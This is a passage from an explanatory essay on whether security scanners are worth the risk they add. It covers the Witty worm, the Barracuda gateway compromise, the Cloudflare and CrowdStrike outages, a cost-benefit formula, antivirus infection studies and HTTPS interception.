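The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004. ISS and eEye announced it on 18 March, when ISS also released fixed versions. The worm appeared the next day, a Friday, at about 8:45 p.m. Pacific time. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, measured its spread for CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic. They used a "network telescope", a block of almost entirely unused addresses that makes up about 1/256 of the internet's address space. Almost no legitimate traffic goes there, so they could identify infected computers from the packets that arrived.

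The whole Witty worm fitted into one packet. Once it controlled a computer, it sent 20,000 copies of itself to random addresses. It then picked a disk number at random, and if the computer had that disk, it overwrote a random part of it with 65 kilobytes of data from the ISS module's file. It repeated these steps until somebody restarted the computer or the damage crashed it permanently. Shannon and Moore called Witty the first widespread internet worm with a destructive payload, and the first to attack a security product.

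Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected computers in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty. They estimated the total at 12,000 at most, compared with at least 75,000 for SQL Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software. Twelve hours after the start, half of the infected computers had stopped sending. The researchers thought the worm had crashed most of these, although network filters and repairs also played a part.

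Witty took about 45 minutes to spread among the computers that were switched on that evening. CAIDA's measurements show that the number of active infected computers levelled off at that point, although the number of infected addresses kept rising, mainly because some computers changed address and were counted twice. Hundreds more computers became active on Saturday morning, presumably when their owners switched them on (CAIDA, 2004). Kumar and colleagues say that Witty infected more than 12,000 computers in 75 minutes, but 75 minutes is also the length of the recording they analysed.

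The worm also missed some vulnerable computers. In SDSC's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004), Shannon says it "nailed just about all of them", but Kumar and colleagues later reconstructed the worm's random number generator and found that it could never produce about ten percent of internet addresses. Because of this programming mistake, most vulnerable computers at those addresses escaped infection.

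### How did 110 computers catch it in ten seconds?

A single copy of the worm sending packets to random addresses had practically no chance of hitting 110 vulnerable computers so quickly. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had started with a list of vulnerable computers or had already broken into them. Kumar and colleagues traced 110 of the early victims to one US military site and also concluded that the attacker had a list. They suspected an ISS insider because the attacker seemed to know where ISS products were installed and had built the worm so fast.

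Errata Security (2014) offers a different explanation. An ordinary computer receives only packets sent to its own address, but an intrusion detector reads all the packets on the link it watches, and any one of them could infect a vulnerable detector. If a detector watched 65,536 addresses, a packet sent to a random address was 65,536 times as likely to reach it as to reach an ordinary computer. By Errata Security's figures, the worm would have infected 90 percent of such detectors within 1.2 seconds, and 90 percent of detectors that watched only 256 addresses within 97 seconds.

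The evidence comes from the filler in the worm's packets. The worm padded each packet to a random length with whatever followed it in memory. The program that launched the attack sent packets of 647 bytes, while the worm never sent fewer than 768. Each computer that the attacker infected directly therefore added at least 121 bytes from its own memory, and all later copies passed these bytes on. If the attacker had directly infected a list of a hundred computers, the recorded packets should have contained about a hundred different versions of those bytes, but Errata Security found two.

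Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. Many of the military computers started sending before the worm had sent a packet to any address in their own block, so it seemed they couldn't have caught it from passing traffic. But Errata Security says that the Army managed detectors at many bases through addresses belonging to one fort, so a detector could have caught the worm from traffic to a different block. This answers the objection and makes its account the more convincing one, although nobody has published how many detectors the Army had or which addresses they watched. Errata Security's account also weakens the case for an insider, which relied partly on the list.

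If Errata Security is right, the worm infected the detectors first because they read other computers' traffic. An attacker can reach a detector that watches thousands of computers by sending traffic to any of their addresses.

Witty's victims had all tried to protect themselves, and a fix had been available for about a day. Shannon and Moore argued that it was unrealistic to expect users to follow security announcements and install every fix immediately. Automatic updates help, but they would not have protected every victim. Microsoft's emergency update for Defender in 2017 took up to 48 hours to reach most computers, roughly twice as long as Witty's victims had to install their fix.

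### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that checks a company's incoming email for spam and malware. To inspect a TAR archive, it ran the tar program through the shell, the part of the operating system that carries out typed commands. The command included the name of a file in the archive, in single quotation marks.

The shell normally treats text between single quotation marks as plain data. But the sender of an archive chooses the names of its files, and a name can contain a single quotation mark. That mark ended the quoted text early, so the shell interpreted what followed as an instruction. If a command between backticks (`) came next, the shell ran it before starting tar. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, found that the gateway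 did not filter these names.

The mistake is the same as in SQL injection. It involves no memory error, so neither a safer programming language nor the compiler protection that Kaspersky had left out would have prevented it.

Larsen and his colleagues investigated the attacks for Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Each archive they recovered held five files of random text, and the attack depended only on the first file's name, which contained a command. The command made the gateway connect to the attackers' server and run further commands from it with the gateway's own privileges. Later attachments had names ending in .jpg or .dat but were still TAR archives, and the attack still worked.

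The emails were badly written, and some contained unfilled placeholders. Mandiant thinks the attackers probably wanted them to look like ordinary spam, so that a filter would catch them or an analyst would not bother to investigate. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) explains that the gateway only had to receive the email, because the flaw was in the scanning process. A message could therefore take over the gateway even if the spam filter correctly marked it as spam.

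The earliest known attack took place on 10 October 2022, and the attackers went unnoticed for more than seven months. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Linked to Novel Chinese APT* (2023), Barracuda learned of unusual traffic from some gateways on 18 May 2023 and found the flaw the next day. The company told Dark Reading that about five percent of active gateways worldwide showed signs of a break-in.

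The attackers took care to stay hidden. They named their main backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return) BarracudaMailService. They also altered some of Barracuda's modules so that a specially written email could reopen the connection. On some gateways, another program hid the backdoor from the list of running processes. Their servers used the same temporary certificates that Barracuda ships with its gateways, probably to disguise the connections as normal traffic to the vendor.

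A mail gateway is useful to a spy because email passes through it and is stored there for a while. On some gateways, the attackers searched stored email for particular people, including academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong and government officials in Southeast Asia. They also used some gateways to explore the rest of the victim's network. Some customers managed their gateways with powerful accounts that also controlled other systems, and the FBI told them to check immediately whether anyone had misused those accounts.

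Mandiant blamed a group it calls UNC4841, which it said with high confidence was spying for China. Almost a third of the affected organisations Mandiant identified were government agencies, and the group's searches matched subjects that matter to the Chinese government. The group also shared servers and code with other operations that Mandiant links to China. Chinese groups often share such resources, so the overlap is stronger evidence of the country than of the particular group, and Mandiant did not connect UNC4841 to any group it already knew.

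### Why customers had to replace the gateways

Barracuda began to distribute fixes on 21 May 2023. Within a day or so, the attackers changed their backdoors to survive the clean-up, and between 22 and 24 May they targeted victims in at least 16 countries. Fixing the flaw could keep new attackers out but didn't remove those already inside. An intruder with full control of a gateway can also falsify what it reports about itself, so its owner can't rely on those reports to confirm that the gateway is clean.

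On 6 June, Barracuda told customers to replace every affected gateway, regardless of which fixes it had received. AUSCERT (2023), an Australian security team, and CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) both repeated the instruction.

The attackers had also prepared for customers replacing their gateways. When a company replaces a device, it usually copies the old settings to the new one. The Record reports that a backdoor called Depthcharge could be copied to a clean gateway along with those settings, and that Mandiant and Barracuda saw this happen. Replacing the hardware was safe only if the customer also treated the old settings as suspect. The attackers put Depthcharge on only about 2.5 percent of the compromised gateways, including some that belonged to governments. According to TechTarget, Mandiant first saw it on 30 May, a week before Barracuda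 told customers to replace their gateways.

In August, the FBI went further than Barracuda and advised customers to remove all gateways of this type. It called the fixes ineffective and said it was still seeing intrusions. It gave no technical details, so it is unclear whether attackers could still exploit the original flaw on a fixed gateway or had kept their access to gateways they had already taken over. Either would justify removing a gateway that had shown signs of an attack, but the case for removing the others depends on evidence the FBI didn't publish.

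The same group found another way in later that year, through Amavis, an open-source virus scanner that also ran on the gateway. Amavis used an open-source library called Spreadsheet::ParseExcel to read Excel files. WA SOC's *Barracuda ESG Appliance Vulnerability* (2023), a warning from the government of Western Australia, reports that the attackers used an Excel attachment to exploit a flaw in this library and run their own code. According to Computer Weekly (2024), they reached only a limited number of gateways, where they installed new versions of their earlier backdoors. Barracuda sent a fix to all active gateways on 21 December 2023. As with Symantec, part of the problem was a parser that the vendor had not written.

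### Attacks on antivirus programs

Another worm, often mentioned alongside Witty, spread through Symantec's business antivirus software in late 2006, about half a year after Symantec had released a fix. It used a flaw in the service that administrators used to manage the software over the network, not in the scanning engine, so a company could block the worm by closing that service to outsiders. Barracuda's customers could not have protected themselves this way, because a mail gateway has to accept email from strangers.

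In January 2021, Microsoft fixed CVE-2021-1647, a memory error in Microsoft Defender's scanning engine, and said that attackers had already exploited it. The error was in the code that unpacks programs compressed with ASProtect, a commercial packing tool, so it closely resembles the ASPack flaw that Ormandy had found in Symantec's engine. Microsoft did not identify the victims or say how many there were. The case shows that attackers use such flaws, but not that they do so often. The Defender exploits of 2026, by contrast, only helped intruders who were already on the computer.

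### Web application firewalls as the way in

In March 2019, an attacker copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada from Capital One, an American bank. The bank kept the data in Amazon's cloud, behind a web application firewall (WAF) that it had configured badly. The attacker got the WAF to send a request to an internal Amazon service that gives each cloud server temporary credentials for its role, the set of permissions assigned to it. The request came from the bank's own server, so the service answered it and the attacker received the credentials.

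The credentials did so much damage because the WAF's role could list the bank's storage areas and copy files from them. A WAF has to read requests and pass them on, but it has no obvious need to read a bank's stored credit card applications. With a narrower role, the same trick would have exposed far less. The attacker misused the permissions the WAF already had and didn't have to take over its code.

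In 2025, attackers exploited several flaws in Fortinet's FortiWeb, another WAF. One, CVE-2025-25257, allowed SQL injection, a type of attack that WAFs are supposed to stop. It was in an interface that connects FortiWeb to other Fortinet products, and attackers used it to install programs that let them return. Another, CVE-2025-64446, let attackers create administrator accounts without logging in. Both flaws were in functions for managing or connecting the device, not in the code that checks requests on their way to a website. Keeping the management interface off the internet would have made the device much harder to attack.

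### A scanner in the software supply chain

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for components with known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of a program. The systems that run these builds often hold passwords and keys, such as those needed to publish the program.

In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy. They also changed the version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, a website where developers store and build software. Projects that used those labels then received code that stole their credentials. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, confirmed the compromise.

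The effects reached other software within days. Malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, appeared on the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's developers linked the incident to their use of Trivy. The total damage is hard to establish because a stolen password can still work long after the malicious version is gone.

The attackers took over Trivy at its source and relied on developers to run it next to valuable secrets. They did not need it to misread a hostile file, so a perfect parser would not have helped. Developers could have limited the damage by specifying the exact code to download, instead of a label that somebody could move to different code, and by keeping publishing keys out of the step that ran Trivy.

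### How common are such attacks?

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. For 2024 it counted 75, of which 33 affected products made mainly for businesses. Twenty of those 33 were in security and networking products. For 2025 it counted about 90, and nearly half affected business products.

These numbers show that attackers want to get into security products, but they don't measure how often attackers got in through the scanning code. The category includes devices that combine a firewall, a VPN (an encrypted connection for remote workers) and a web page for administrators. The products Google named for 2024 included Ivanti's Connect Secure, a VPN, and Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. Attackers exploited one flaw in the Palo Alto software's remote-access function and another in its management page. Counting these as attacks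 on scanners would make inspection look much more dangerous than the evidence supports.

The totals also leave out some attacks that went through inspection code. Witty, for example, would not have counted as a zero-day because ISS had released its fix the day before. A useful count would sort every exploited flaw by the function that contained it and include flaws that attackers used after the fix.

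Management flaws may be more common in these counts partly because they are easier to use. An attacker who can create an administrator account doesn't need to corrupt memory or guess where code is loaded. Antivirus engines also update themselves quickly, which leaves attackers less time to use a flaw after it becomes public. But attacks through scanned input may be harder to notice, since the hostile file arrives the same way as any other. The Barracuda attackers went undiscovered for seven months, so there have probably been more of these attacks than we know about.

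## What happens when a scanner crashes or blocks everything?

A scanner that fails can stop the system it protects, because every request or file has to pass through it first. If the WAF in front of an online shop stalls, customers see an error page even though the shop's server is working. In 2019, 2024 and 2025, mistakes at two security companies took down many websites and computers this way, without any attacker. Attackers can also cause such failures.

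If the scanner fails open, the shop can keep trading but has no protection, while a scanner that fails closed shuts out customers along with attackers. In the accidents described here, the scanners failed closed because of how engineers had built them, and nobody made that choice at the time.

### A rule that ran too long

On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare released a new WAF rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website deliver the attacker's script to other visitors. The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes text. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reduces the harmful part of the pattern to `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` matches any text, including none, so the pattern matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text.

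The second wildcard is unnecessary, since the pattern would match the same requests without it, but it creates a lot of extra work. Cloudflare's engine used backtracking. It gave each wildcard as much text as possible, and if the rest of the pattern didn't fit, it went back and tried again with less. For the text x=x, it has to try six ways of dividing the text:

| First wildcard | Second wildcard | Next character | Equals sign? |
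|---|---|---|---|
| x=x | nothing | none left | No |
| x= | x | none left | No |
| x= | nothing | x | No |
| x | =x | none left | No |
| x | = | x | No |
| x | nothing | = | Yes |

The whole match takes 23 steps with one x after the equals sign, 33 with two, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts fit n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of those x's. If the formula holds for longer text, 1,000 x's take about a million steps and 10,000 take about a hundred million. Text without an equals sign takes even more steps (4,067 for twenty x's alone), because the engine has to try every possibility before the match fails.

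Within minutes, the rule pushed the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network to nearly 100 percent usage. One of Graham-Cumming's colleagues told him that the company had lost 80 percent of its traffic. The rule was in a test mode that records matches without blocking anything, but the WAF still had to run it to check for matches.

Cloudflare released the rule at 13:42 UTC, and the first alarm followed three minutes later. Engineers first suspected a new kind of attack, then identified the WAF as the cause at 14:00. They needed another seven minutes to switch it off, partly because their control panel depended on the failing network. Customers could not reach their dashboards for the same reason. Traffic returned to normal at 14:09, after 27 minutes. The WAF stayed off worldwide until 14:52, so Cloudflare had in effect switched from failing closed to failing open, though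 its other protections kept running.

### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that companies use to detect attacks on their computers. Falcon's sensor, which runs on each computer, receives new detection rules as data files, so CrowdStrike can add rules without changing the sensor's code.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 fields that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. A rule that checked the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of the list of values.

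For almost five months, no rule required the sensor to read the 21st value, because the tests and the first rules that CrowdStrike released had a wildcard in that field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which looked for specific content there. A validation program had checked both rules, but it wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The next time Windows reported relevant activity, the sensor read past the end of the list, treated what it found as a memory address and tried to read from that address.

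This was a memory error, like those in the unpackers, but the sensor only read from the wrong place and didn't write to it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) states that the company's analysis and an outside review found no way for an attacker to exploit it.

The error did so much damage because the code ran in the Windows kernel. An ordinary program that reads an invalid address crashes alone, but a kernel driver that does so crashes the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A kernel driver can observe activity across the whole system, start before some malware does, and resist attempts to switch it off, even by an attacker with administrator rights. But it "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application".

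CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew the faulty file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

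Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, because it was still on their disks. The driver loads early when Windows starts, so many of them crashed again on every restart until somebody removed the file. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

### An outage during the React2Shell emergency

Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 happened while the company was gradually raising its WAF's inspection limit to one megabyte because of React2Shell. The increase itself didn't cause the outage. But an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the larger request bodies, so engineers turned it off at 08:47 UTC on 5 December, using a system that updates every server within seconds.

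The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the WAF run another set of rules. Cloudflare had an emergency switch for disabling rules but had never used it on a rule of this kind. The switch correctly skipped the test rules. The program then tried to read their results, which did not exist, and stopped with an error.

Affected websites answered almost every request with an error message for about 25 minutes. They accounted for roughly 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. All of them used an older version of Cloudflare's proxy together with its managed WAF rules. Customers on the same proxy without those rules stayed online.

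Cloudflare later restored the smaller default inspection limit for paying customers. *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) links the reversal to a higher rate of false alarms. Free plans, which had not seen such a rise, kept the larger limit. Websites on the Enterprise plan went back to 128 kilobytes, so an attacker can again hide an attack behind enough filler unless the owner asks Cloudflare for the higher limit.

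### Crashing a scanner on purpose

An attacker who finds a rule like Cloudflare's from 2019 can send it long texts that cause as much backtracking as possible. Exploiting a flaw that crashes the scanner takes even less effort. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-3393 PAN-OS* describes such a flaw in the part of the company's firewalls that checks DNS requests, which computers send to look up the address behind a website's name. An attacker without an account could restart the firewall with a single specially made packet. Repeated packets put the firewall into maintenance mode, where it stayed until someone intervened.

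Palo Alto Networks knew of customers whose firewalls had failed while blocking malicious DNS packets, so the scanner had classified the packets correctly before it failed. Only firewalls that logged the results of their DNS checks were vulnerable. Owners who could not install the fix immediately could turn off this logging, which kept their firewalls running but meant they no longer recorded malicious requests.

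SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks Patches Firewall Zero-Day Exploited for DoS Attacks* reports that attackers had used the flaw before Palo Alto Networks released a fix in December 2024. The company didn't publish the number of victims, and some of the senders may not have been trying to crash anything.

### Emergency channels for routine changes

All three faulty changes at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike went out through channels designed for emergencies, although none of them had to reach everyone at once. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was a routine improvement. CrowdStrike's rules collected information about possible new attack techniques, and the tool that Cloudflare turned off in 2025 had no effect on customers' traffic.

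Both companies were more careful with ordinary software. Cloudflare tried new programs on its own employees first, then on small groups of customers, which could take hours or days. CrowdStrike released its sensor software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but this option didn't apply to the detection rules.

Quick updates are sometimes necessary. Cloudflare had its first React2Shell rule in place before the flaw became public, and a delay of several days would have made the rule nearly useless. But a staged release doesn't have to take days. In both Cloudflare outages, automatic alarms went off within about three minutes. If the company had tried each change on a few servers for ten minutes, it would probably have noticed both mistakes, and an urgent rule would have reached everyone else only slightly later.

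The tests before release missed the problems because they left out the conditions that caused them. In 2019, Cloudflare sent a large collection of requests through the WAF to check which ones it blocked, but didn't measure processor time. The tests' total running time didn't increase either, so the test requests evidently caused little backtracking. A safeguard that limited processor use would have helped, but engineers had accidentally removed it weeks earlier while trying to make the WAF use less processing power. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field.

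Unlike the parser mistakes that Wheeler and Mehta found in antivirus engines, which could stay hidden until somebody sent a hostile file, the mistakes that made scanners crash or block everything caused failures in ordinary use almost as soon as the changes arrived. Even a short trial with real traffic would therefore have been very effective at catching them.

### Did the repairs hold?

After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare restored the limit on processor use and inspected all 3,868 of its managed WAF rules. It also planned to replace its regular expression engine with one that tracks all possible matches simultaneously and reads each character only once. With this method, which Ken Thompson published in 1968, doubling the length of the text only doubles the work. Graham-Cumming wrote that such an outage would "never recur", and neither of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 involved a regular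 expression.

The wider repairs were less successful. Cloudflare had promised in 2019 to release WAF rules in stages except in emergencies, but other data and settings could still reach the whole network at once. On 18 November 2025, it distributed a faulty file to the part of its system that identifies automated visitors. The file had doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, as Sims explains in *And so this is how a tiny Cloudflare update broke huge chunks*. The outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare then began staging releases of such data, but had not finished when the December outage happened 17 days later.

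Cloudflare's plan after the second outage, *Code Orange*, also included removing dependencies that could lock staff out of their own systems during an incident. Graham-Cumming had described the same problem more than six years earlier.

Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that this work was complete. In February, a change made as part of the work had caused another outage, though no scanner was involved. The outage lasted more than six hours and cut off about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare outage explained*. The period since May is too short to tell whether the new procedures prevent large outages.

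CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list and corrected the number of values, which together rule out a repeat of the crash. The company also began to test every field with specific content, release rules in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. Staged releases are probably the most valuable of these changes, because they also limit the damage from mistakes nobody anticipated. CrowdStrike's reports date from the weeks after the outage, so they provide no evidence of how well the new procedure works.

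Members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus companies now commit to testing how they would handle an incident, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment*. Microsoft is also helping vendors move more of their software out of the kernel.

### Open, closed or the last working version

After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare decided that its systems should no longer drop requests because of a damaged configuration file. Instead, they should go back to a version known to work or pass traffic through without scoring it. For some services, customers would probably be able to choose between failing open and failing closed.

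The December outage shows why the customer should make that choice. If the WAF had failed open, the affected websites would have stayed online without its rules, two days after React2Shell became public and with a working exploit already circulating. Owners who had updated React would have lost little protection against that flaw, but for those who had not, an intruder on the server could easily have done more harm than 25 minutes offline.

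When a faulty update causes the failure, returning to the last working version is better than failing open or closed, because the older rules still stop most of what the new ones would. Rolling back doesn't help against hostile input that exploits a flaw in both versions. If Palo Alto's firewalls had failed open, anyone could have switched off their protection with a single packet. Failing open is therefore safer after an operator's mistake than after a crash caused by traffic, but a scanner that has just crashed may be unable to detect which happened.

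## When is a scanner worth the risk it adds?

A scanner is worth its risk if it prevents greater losses than it causes. For an ordinary Windows computer, the evidence favours running an antivirus program, but it doesn't show that another company's product does better than the one that comes with Windows. Scanners on mail servers and in front of websites are harder to judge, because an attacker who takes over just one of them can do far more damage. Safeguards such as sandboxes can reduce the risk enough to make a scanner worth running, although none of them deals with all four kinds of failure.

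### The comparison as a formula

Suppose that N attacks a year would succeed without the scanner, that each causes an average loss of L, and that the scanner stops a share s of them. Suppose also that attackers have a yearly chance p of breaking in through the scanner itself, and that such a break-in costs C. The scanner pays when

N × L × s > p × C

The left side is the average yearly saving, and the right side is the average yearly cost of the added risk. In an invented example, a company suffers two successful attacks a year, each costing 10,000, and a scanner would stop half of them. The scanner would save 2 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 a year, but a break-in through it would cost 1,000,000.

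| Yearly chance of a break-in through the scanner | Average yearly cost | Average yearly saving | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 gained |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Even |
| 2% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 lost |

The company would find it hard to tell from experience which row it is in. Even if the chance of a break-in is 2 percent a year, it has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. The scanner would look like a good purchase throughout that time because it stops an attack every year.

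The saving includes only attacks that nothing else would have stopped, so a second scanner is worth less than the first. If it stops half of what the first one misses, it saves 5,000 a year. But its own 0.5 percent chance of a break-in costs 5,000 a year on average, so the company gains nothing. This example quantifies the warning from n.runs about sending each email through several engines.

The formula leaves out the scanner's price, false alarms and outages. An outage that costs 30,000 once every ten years adds 3,000 to the yearly cost, which would use up more than half the gain in the first row.

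Real values for these quantities are hard to find. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial malware detectors, included a cost model and listed its weaknesses. For example, the model's estimate may be accurate for the first computer that malware reaches, but it doesn't scale to a whole network, because modern products automatically block malware they have already encountered. The evaluation concludes that such cost-benefit models need "untenable assumptions". The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for deciding whether a scanner is worth its risk.

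The chance p is the least certain number. Barracuda estimated that about five percent of its active gateways showed signs of a break-in, which is close to a measurement of p. But that estimate covers one campaign of about seven months, so the average over the product's lifetime was probably much lower. There is even less evidence for home computers. Microsoft confirmed that attackers had used a flaw in Defender's engine before January 2021, but did not say how many victims there were.

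### Do computers with antivirus have fewer infections?

The largest comparison uses data from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which Windows Update runs every month on more than a billion computers. The tool looks for certain common kinds of malware and records whether an antivirus program is running and up to date. *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) analysed the tool's reports from June to September 2014. It compared 126 countries, using data from roughly 32 million computers.

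On average across these countries, the tool found malware on 1.33 percent of the computers whose antivirus program stayed on and up to date for the whole period. Among computers whose antivirus program was outdated, expired, inactive or missing, it found malware on 21.43 percent. Other comparisons give smaller differences:

| Data | With protection | Without protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
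| Microsoft's removal tool, June to September 2014 | 1.33% | 21.43% | 16 |
| Microsoft, July 2012 to June 2013 | Not given | Not given | 7.1 |
| SurfRight's online scanner, 55 days in 2009 | 32% | 46% | 1.4 |

The middle row comes from Microsoft's *New infection rate data for unprotected computers*, which compares computers that never had protection with computers that always had it. An earlier Microsoft report put the ratio at 5.5, according to ITBusiness.ca. SurfRight, a security company, collected its data from 107,435 people who scanned their computers with its product.

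All of these figures favour antivirus programs, but they don't measure how many infections the programs prevented. People who keep their antivirus program up to date probably also update Windows and avoid suspicious downloads, so they would have fewer infections anyway. An infection can also be the reason a computer counts as unprotected, since some malware switches off the antivirus program. Both effects make antivirus look better than it is. SurfRight's data probably has the opposite bias. Many people run an additional scanner because they already suspect an infection, which would raise both percentages and narrow the gap between them.

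In the 2014 data, unprotected computers had fewer infections in countries where more people had working protection, with a strong correlation of −0.85. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues offer two explanations. Protected computers may shield the others by not passing malware on. Or people in those countries may simply be more careful, in which case antivirus doesn't account for all of the difference between protected and unprotected computers. The researchers describe their study as exploratory and don't claim to have identified a cause.

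Studies of other protections have the same problem. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, cites a finding that 69 percent of attacked organisations with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid a ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the organisations that used it were probably better run in general. Woods and Böhme also warn in *SoK* that simple correlations between security measures and harm can be spurious.

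### How much does an antivirus program miss?

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) provides more detail from a tiny field study in Montreal, which followed 50 people for four months in 2011 and 2012. Each participant bought an identical laptop with a Trend Micro antivirus program at a reduced price and used it as their own. Every month the researchers examined the laptops with other diagnostic tools to find what the program had missed.

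The program detected 95 different threats on 19 of the 50 laptops, 28 of them on a single machine. The researchers found another 20 threats on ten laptops, so the program had caught 95 of 115, or 83 percent. Two commercial laboratories gave the same vendor 98 and 99 percent for that period. Most of the missed threats were minor, such as toolbars that changed the browser's home page. If only the seven advertising programs and one fake antivirus program are counted as misses, the detection rate rises to 92 percent, still below the laboratory scores.

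This suggests that laboratory tests overstate the share s in the formula, but the size of the gap is uncertain because one unlucky user could change the result. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* by Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), an earlier paper on the same study, names a different Trend Micro product and counts 18 missed threats instead of 20. Trend Micro paid for part of the research.

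The researchers inferred that about one in three new computers would have been infected within four months without antivirus. The data don't fully support this inference, because the study had no group without antivirus and some of the detected files might never have run.

Expert users may encounter more threats than other people, which is surprising because they might seem to need a scanner least. Seven of the nine participants who rated high on technical experience encountered at least one threat, compared with 16 of the other 41. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but two larger studies that the researchers cite also found more malware among software developers and technical staff. These users may take more risks, or they may just use their computers more.

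Newer tests mostly measure detection rather than the benefit to the owner. In *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023), all eight commercial antivirus programs tested stopped most samples of real ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment, before they could run. Bitdefender and Malwarebytes caught the rest after they started running and undid the damage. But in tests that imitated individual actions typical of ransomware, the programs reacted only to the deletion of Windows' backup copies. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on recognising known samples, so new ransomware may be more likely to get through.

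Sophos' *Quantifying ROI* compares actual losses under different kinds of security products, using 282 insurance claims from 232 organisations. It can't show whether having a scanner is better than having none, because it has no group without protection and every organisation in it had already suffered an attack. Sophos also sells some of the products.

Across the studies in the 2024 review, the best predictor of harm was the size of an organisation's attack surface, followed by how quickly the organisation installed security fixes. In one study, organisations that had hardened their systems, for example by removing unneeded functions, were 5.58 times less likely to file an insurance claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next most effective measure. "Attack surface" in these studies mostly means services open to the internet and the complexity of the whole system, so the ranking offers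 little evidence about parsers inside a scanner. Both authors are affiliated with Coalition, an insurer whose own report is one of the 18 studies. Still, the ranking is a reason to update and simplify a system before adding a scanner to it.

### Scanners that weaken encryption

Some scanners create a risk on every website the user visits, even if the site sends nothing hostile. Most web traffic travels over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the website so that nothing in between can read it, including a scanner. To inspect the traffic, a scanner has to intercept it by ending the browser's encrypted connection itself, reading the contents and opening a second encrypted connection to the website. The browser accepts this because whoever installed the scanner has set the computer to trust certificates that the scanner issues.

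When a scanner intercepts encrypted web traffic, the browser can check only its connection to the scanner. If the scanner accepts a forged certificate or uses weak encryption on its connection to the website, the browser shows no warning. An attacker on the network between the scanner and the website may then be able to read passwords or change pages.

In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how often encrypted web traffic is intercepted. Each browser opens encrypted connections in its own recognisable way and names itself in its requests. If a request names Firefox but the connection wasn't opened the way Firefox opens one, something between the browser and the site probably opened it. The researchers found interception in 4 to 10 percent of encrypted web traffic, according to *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*,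 a summary by Bursztein, one of the researchers.

Researchers measured traffic to Firefox's update servers, a group of online shops and websites behind Cloudflare. The Register (2017) reports that interception made 97 percent of the intercepted Firefox connections less secure, as well as 32 percent of those to the shops and 54 percent of those to the Cloudflare sites. Devices on company networks did particularly badly, with severe weaknesses in 58 percent of the connections they intercepted. Of 12 such devices the researchers tested, one earned an A, six a C and five an F. Some products contained encryption libraries that were years out of date, and Ormandy had found the same neglect in Symantec's unpackers.

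Antivirus programs on the computer had similar weaknesses. The journalist Hanno Böck examined three popular ones in 2015 and found that all made connections less secure, according to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*.

To exploit a weakened connection, an attacker also needs a suitable position on the network. Interception made some outdated browsers' connections slightly more secure. The figures are almost ten years old, and vendors may have improved their products since. But the study shows that a scanner can add to p even if it judges every file correctly. An antivirus program on the computer can avoid this risk by not intercepting the connection and checking a download when the browser saves it. A device on the network has to intercept the connection to inspect the download, because otherwise it sees only encrypted data.

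### The dispute over third-party antivirus

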